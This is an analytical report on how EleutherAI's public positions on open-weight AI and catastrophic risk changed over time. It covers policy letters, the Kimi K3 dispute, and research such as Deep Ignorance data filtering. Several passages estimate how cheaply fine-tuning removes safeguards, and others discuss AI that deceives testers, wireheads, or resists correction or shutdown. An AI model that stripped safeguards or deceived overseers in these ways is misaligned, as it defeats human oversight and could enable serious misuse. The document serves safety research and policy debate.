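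They said the bill defined reasonable assurance too vaguely, and that developers could not responsibly certify what strangers would do with their models. They compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also wanted clearer rules for the new state agency that would decide which models the law covered, and a wider definition of open-source AI that included releases with some legal or technical restrictions. They praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, which would give researchers access to computing power, and described themselves as "strong proponents of effective AI regulation".

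The comparison with a word processor is weak because a word processor adds almost nothing to a criminal's ability to write a ransom note, whereas Wiener was worried about models that might make a much worse crime possible. The signatories' argument about certification was stronger, because nobody had a test that could show a model was safe in every use.

They also suggested that regulators loosen the criteria as AI "proves not to cause 'critical harms'". The founders had reasoned similarly about models of GPT-3's size, but they had also set an upper limit, and the 2024 letter includes no such limit.

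SB 1047 posed little threat to EleutherAI at first, because it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, far more than the institute could afford. EleutherAI was defending the wider community that builds on other developers' open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

### How far did the audience change the argument?

| Text | Harms named | Reasons for openness | Limits on release | Intended reader |
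|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 2021 post | AI takeover, malicious use, disinformation | Safety research needs weights; secrecy is futile | No release of an unprecedentedly large model | People worried about AI risk |
| EleutherAI and others, EU paper, 2023 | Bias, security and environmental harms | Scrutiny, reproducibility, competition | None, but more duties for some models | EU negotiators |
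| Biderman, Senate statement, 2023 | Bias, unreliable models, false assurances of safety | Research, innovation, US leadership | None | US senators |
| EleutherAI, index critique, 2023 | Weak accountability, misleading corporate claims | Reproducibility, independent oversight | None | Researchers and regulators |
| NTIA comment, 2024, in the Open Source Initiative's summary | Models unsafe for a particular use, loss of privacy | Local control, inspection, lower costs | None; opposed restrictions | A federal agency |
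| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, California letter, 2024 | "Critical harms" (the bill's term), harm to civil rights | Science, small business, safety testing | None, but duties in proportion to each party's role | A state senator |

EleutherAI's readers changed. In 2021 it was answering people who already took AI risk seriously, and it invited them to continue the argument in the alignment channel of its Discord server. Its later texts went to officials deciding on documentation, funding or liability. A discussion of transformative AI would not have helped the European Parliament decide whether to count checkpoints as models. The founders may also have been adjusting to their readers when they revised the GPT-NeoX-20B paper for an academic workshop.

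But the audience can't fully explain what EleutherAI chose to emphasize. MIRI's comment to NTIA, sent at the same time as EleutherAI's, focused on catastrophe, so commenters could evidently raise the subject there. Wiener's bill was about catastrophic harm, yet EleutherAI and its partners still responded mostly with points about burdens and definitions.

Joint authorship may explain some of this. Mozilla and Hugging Face never shared the founders' 2021 argument, and a letter from three organizations tends to contain what all three can agree on. The Open Source Initiative may also have dropped a passage about severe risks when it condensed EleutherAI's NTIA comment to a paragraph. Biderman's Senate statement is therefore the best evidence of how the institute chose to present itself when it spoke alone. In it, she discussed the institute's founding, safety and the dangers of closed models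 without mentioning existential risk.

The institute's needs had also changed. It had salaries to pay, it depended on other people's computers, and legal uncertainty over training data directly threatened its work. These were good reasons to ask lawmakers for computing power and clarity on copyright, whatever its leaders thought about the long-term danger.

### Kimi K3 and the 2026 open letter

The dispute over open weights intensified sharply in July 2026. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and promised to release the weights on July 27. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the lead of either closed models over open ones or American models over Chinese ones had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. The US government began considering how to respond, and technology companies feared that it would restrict open models.

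The founders' example of a model too large to release was one with a quadrillion parameters, about 360 times the size of Kimi K3. But their 2022 argument for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B relied on that model being far behind the state of the art. Kimi K3 is a few months behind the best models, so anyone defending its release would need other reasons.

EleutherAI signed an open letter, dated July 24, in which many companies offered such reasons, but it signed after the letter first came out. The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, without EleutherAI. EleutherAI is among the more than 270 signatories listed by August 3 in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

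The signatories argued that open weights promote competition, give customers control over their data and help defenders prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks. They conceded that modified versions of a released model are "difficult to trace or reverse", but opposed premature restrictions and wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They also asked for more computing power for researchers, as Biderman had in 2023.

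Waiting for demonstrated harm makes more sense for some dangers than for others. An Astral Codex Ten essay suggests that criminals using open models to hack would probably cause limited damage at first, and that governments would then react. A superintelligent AI planning to take over would try to avoid giving such a warning. The essay is neutral on banning open weights, partly because closed models should reach dangerous abilities first, giving people some months to prepare. They would have less time as the gap between closed and open models narrows.

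The letter did not settle what developers should have to do before a release. Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position three days later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026), but he wanted mandatory safety testing for both open and closed models. EleutherAI's signature doesn't show what it thinks of that proposal. In 2023 it accepted risk assessment as a basic duty for foundation models, which is at least compatible with some testing before release.

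Neither EleutherAI nor Biderman seems to have explained publicly why the institute signed, and she does not seem to have commented on Kimi K3 itself. EleutherAI's motives are hard to infer from the other signatories, which include Palantir, DoorDash and OpenAI, whose secrecy about GPT-3 had led to EleutherAI's founding. Biderman had wanted more openness in 2023 than the signatories requested in 2026. She had complained to the Senate that even companies that released their trained models were hiding how they had trained them. The signatories defended the release of weights but did not ask any company to publish its training data.

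## Did EleutherAI stop working on severe AI risks?

EleutherAI kept working on severe AI risks after Leahy and Black left. At first this work included research on AI systems that deceive people or tamper with their own rewards, which is close to what had worried the founders. By 2025 its most ambitious safety project focused on human attackers, and EleutherAI was trying to make open models less useful to anyone planning a biological weapon.

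In its longer retrospective in early 2023, EleutherAI said it planned new work on alignment and interpretability, and wanted to be "significantly more involved with the broader alignment community". It no longer felt obliged to supply the world with models. GPT-NeoX-20B had once been the largest freely available language model, but by the end of 2022 it was in a three-way tie for sixth largest. EleutherAI wrote that studying such models "was always the plan", and the founders had already said much the same in 2021.

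### Pythia, latent knowledge and Minetest

The first large result was Pythia, a set of models that EleutherAI later used as an example in its response to the EU. Every model in it read the same text in the same order, and copies saved during training show how each one changed. Biderman pointed out in a June 2023 interview that most interpretability researchers were studying finished models. With Pythia, a researcher who finds that a model can recite a passage can look up when the model read it and compare the copies from before and after. The researcher can also check whether smaller models, which read the passage at the same point, memorized it too. If each model had read the text in a different order, it would be hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of order.

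EleutherAI put a first version of Pythia online on December 16, 2022, with models from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. Its own researchers used the models to study memorization, how models pick up social biases, and how the frequency of a fact in the training data affects what a model learns. Two papers cited the models within a week, whereas nobody had made a serious request for the partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B. Pythia provides the kind of access the founders had said safety researchers needed, though it isn't itself research on catastrophe. A habit of deceiving people would also have to develop at some point in training, and researchers can practice looking for such changes on small models.

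The tuned lens shows how a language model arrives at a prediction. The model processes text in a series of layers, and only the last layer produces the prediction. An older tool, the logit lens, reads each earlier layer as if it were the last. The tuned lens first learns a small correction for each layer, which makes the readings more reliable. Biderman and two others developed it in early 2022, but it made little progress until Nora Belrose took it over. She and her colleagues published it in 2023.

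Belrose's work grew into several projects on eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding what a model internally represents as true even when its answers are false. If a model has learned that a plan is dangerous and also that its users like to hear that their plans are safe, its reassurances can't be trusted, but its activations might still show that it represents the plan as dangerous. One aim was to detect what EleutherAI called "deceptive-like" behavior. In late 2023, Biderman was still telling the Senate about research on models' internal beliefs.

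The project closest to the founders' fears used Minetest, an open-source engine for games set in worlds made of blocks. In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and textbooks draw the agent and its environment as separate boxes. EleutherAI objected that a real agent is part of its environment, as are the reward and whatever people use to correct the agent. A capable agent might therefore seize the reward signal instead of doing its task (known as wireheading) or interfere with attempts to correct it. EleutherAI planned to modify Minetest to look for incentives to do either. Its 2026 account of its work mentions deception but not Minetest or wireheading, so the project seems to have lapsed.

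### Deep Ignorance

Most safeguards teach a finished model to refuse certain requests or to suppress what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone who has the weights can undo these safeguards with several hundred steps of further training or fewer. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. Biderman had the original idea.

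EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same work, said that safeguards matter more "as open-weight models begin to approach the frontier". In 2022, the founders' defense had been that GPT-NeoX-20B was well behind the frontier. EleutherAI was now preparing for open models too advanced for that defense to apply.

The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.3 to list about 6,000 terms from 24,453 papers on subjects related to biological threats. The filter's first stage searched more than 400 million documents for these terms and let through the roughly 90% that contained fewer than two. In the second stage, a small classifier could check whether each remaining document was really about the unwanted subjects. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the models.

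O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as one of the Pythia models. They trained each on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They left one model's data unfiltered. For the "strong filter", they discarded every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the more specialized data they used at the end. The "weak filter" differed only in the final stage, where they used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged, and discarded 4.96%. They kept the rest of the training the same so they could attribute differences between the models to the filtering.

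EleutherAI tested the models on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, using WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions. Random guessing should score 25%, but EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. So it dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868 questions. It also made a version of the test in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their general abilities hardly changed, although EleutherAI reported slightly lower general knowledge with the strong filter.

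The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing when a harmful subject comes up. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. The researchers then trained the models on the WMDP papers about threat-related biology for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Circuit breaking failed early in this training. It also failed when they trained on ordinary Wikipedia text instead, so a hospital that adapted such a model to its own records might remove the safeguard by accident. The filtered models learned none of the missing biology from Wikipedia. They learned some of it from the papers but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end.

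Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a fact that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the abstract, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of their defenses held against further training combined with the abstracts. They noted that a person who can search for the information could use it without the model's help. That seems right for a single fact, but less so when a model can combine many sources and explain them to a novice.

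The models were also small and answered only in text, and had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers stopped training once the models passed 50% on the standard biology test, and said the models could not compete with other open models of similar size. Kimi K3, the open model behind the dispute of July 2026, is about 400 times as large.

### How much protection does filtering give?

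O'Brien and colleagues admitted that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of further training. The filtered models had not fully caught up by then, but an attacker could continue training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that one 10,000-step attack costs about $50 in computing. They assumed that the reported 17 hours on two chips covered all four attack runs. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170 at the same price, which is still very little.

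Data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggested that collecting good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. There may be cheaper ways to get it. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that training open models on harmless answers from well-guarded frontier models closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful capabilities. If the same works on filtered models, an attacker could get much of the material from a chatbot.

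In its blog post on Deep Ignorance, EleutherAI claimed only "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness", and hoped that resistance would be enough against attackers who lack data. Deep Ignorance might stop an amateur but would do little to stop a government. When EleutherAI argued for release in 2021 on the grounds that secrecy was futile, it neglected attackers who lack data.

The researchers released their models and code but, "in an abundance of caution", withheld the text they had filtered out. This was a small exception to EleutherAI's usual openness, made for the same reason Leahy had given for keeping secrets at Conjecture.

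Most of the published follow-up in 2026 came from elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from proteins instead of text. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other performance largely unchanged. Both the effect and the cost of undoing it grew with model size. But further training on the missing proteins restored the performance of their largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, for no more than about $80, and they concluded that filtering was "not durable".

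Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a harsher method. They filtered out medical text and also interrupted normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting it. To match an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much further training on medical text as a model protected by filtering alone. If that carried over to Deep Ignorance, an attack would still cost only about $1,000 in computing, but the shortage of data would matter more. The attacker would need some 6 billion tokens of threat-related text, or would have to repeat the same papers about 40 times, which might work much less well.

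EleutherAI does not seem to have published a direct sequel of its own to *Deep Ignorance* (2026), which appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper's two lead authors also helped write a survey, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues' *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), with researchers from organizations including Hugging Face and the safety group FAR.AI. EleutherAI now runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI. It has said little about the program, but judging by its name, the program seems to support more work on building safeguards into models during training.

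### Why filtering does not address loss of control

Deep Ignorance partly answers the objection that anyone can retrain an open model to ignore its safeguards. An attacker can remove a model's refusals in minutes, but if the model never learned the dangerous knowledge, the attacker has to find that knowledge and teach it to the model. Leaving knowledge out of a model helps only with dangers that depend on specialized knowledge.

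O'Brien and colleagues discussed this limit. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a filter can remove scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of documents, but that propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge and can emerge even after filtering. This hypothesis fits the results they had.

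If they are right, filtering can do little about an AI that deceives its operators or resists shutdown. Such a system would rely on planning, programming and persuasion, which developers want to keep and which models don't learn from any small set of documents. Without knowledge of virology, the system might lack one way of killing large numbers of people, but it could look the subject up, much as the filtered models used the abstracts.

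The January 2026 highlights also report that text about AI in the training data made models more misaligned, while adding invented documents about well-behaved AI late in training cut misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%. This work is closer to the founders' concerns than filtering biology data is. For an open model, though, someone would also have to show that the good behavior survives further training. O'Brien has since started building Geodesic Research, a lab for compute-intensive safety research.

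### What EleutherAI said about the dangers in 2026

In May 2026 EleutherAI still listed alignment and interpretability as separate research areas on its website. It now lists open-source AI, science and safety. Under safety, EleutherAI says it develops safeguards for open-weight models "that survive fine-tuning", a stronger claim than its 2025 results support. It also studies "behavioral failures such as deception, sycophancy, and evaluation awareness". Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and evaluation awareness means a model recognizes that it is being tested, which might lead it to behave better than it otherwise would.

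The safeguards mainly address misuse, which could be catastrophic if it involved a biological weapon. The research on behavior is relevant to loss of control, because safety tests are unreliable if a model detects that it is being tested and deceives the testers. EleutherAI does not make that connection when it describes the research. Its mission statement calls AI "both highly promising and potentially dangerous" and describes research on interpretability and alignment as "of utmost importance for AI governance". The statement does not mention extinction or AI escaping human control, and it gives most weight to the worry that a handful of companies will make the decisions about AI.

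Biderman was blunter in August 2026 on Shwartz-Ziv and Roush's podcast *The Information Bottleneck*. In quotations from the episode, she says that if the goal is to make the world as safe as possible, nobody should be developing frontier models, "just full stop". She also says that recent AI progress surprised her, although she had long expected faster progress than most people did. Her statement about frontier models sounds close to Leahy's position, but it is conditional on the goal being maximum safety and is not a call for a ban. Someone who also cares about democracy, as she said she does, might not put safety above everything else.

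Her remark is also compatible with EleutherAI's signing of the open letter defending open weights a few weeks earlier. Someone can wish that nobody were building frontier models and still think that, if companies do build them, other people should have access. She saw no reason to think wide access to AI would help cyberattackers more than defenders in the long run. Her filtering work suggests that she considers biology a harder case for openness.

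Biderman also said that the way to make the world safer is to make AIs "less agentic", meaning less able to pursue goals on their own. That is much closer to worrying about loss of control than anything in her 2023 policy statements. That goal is also difficult to reconcile with open weights, because anyone who downloads a model that only answers questions can train it to act or connect it to software that lets it act. Filtering the training data offers little help, because agency depends on general skills that developers could not easily filter out.
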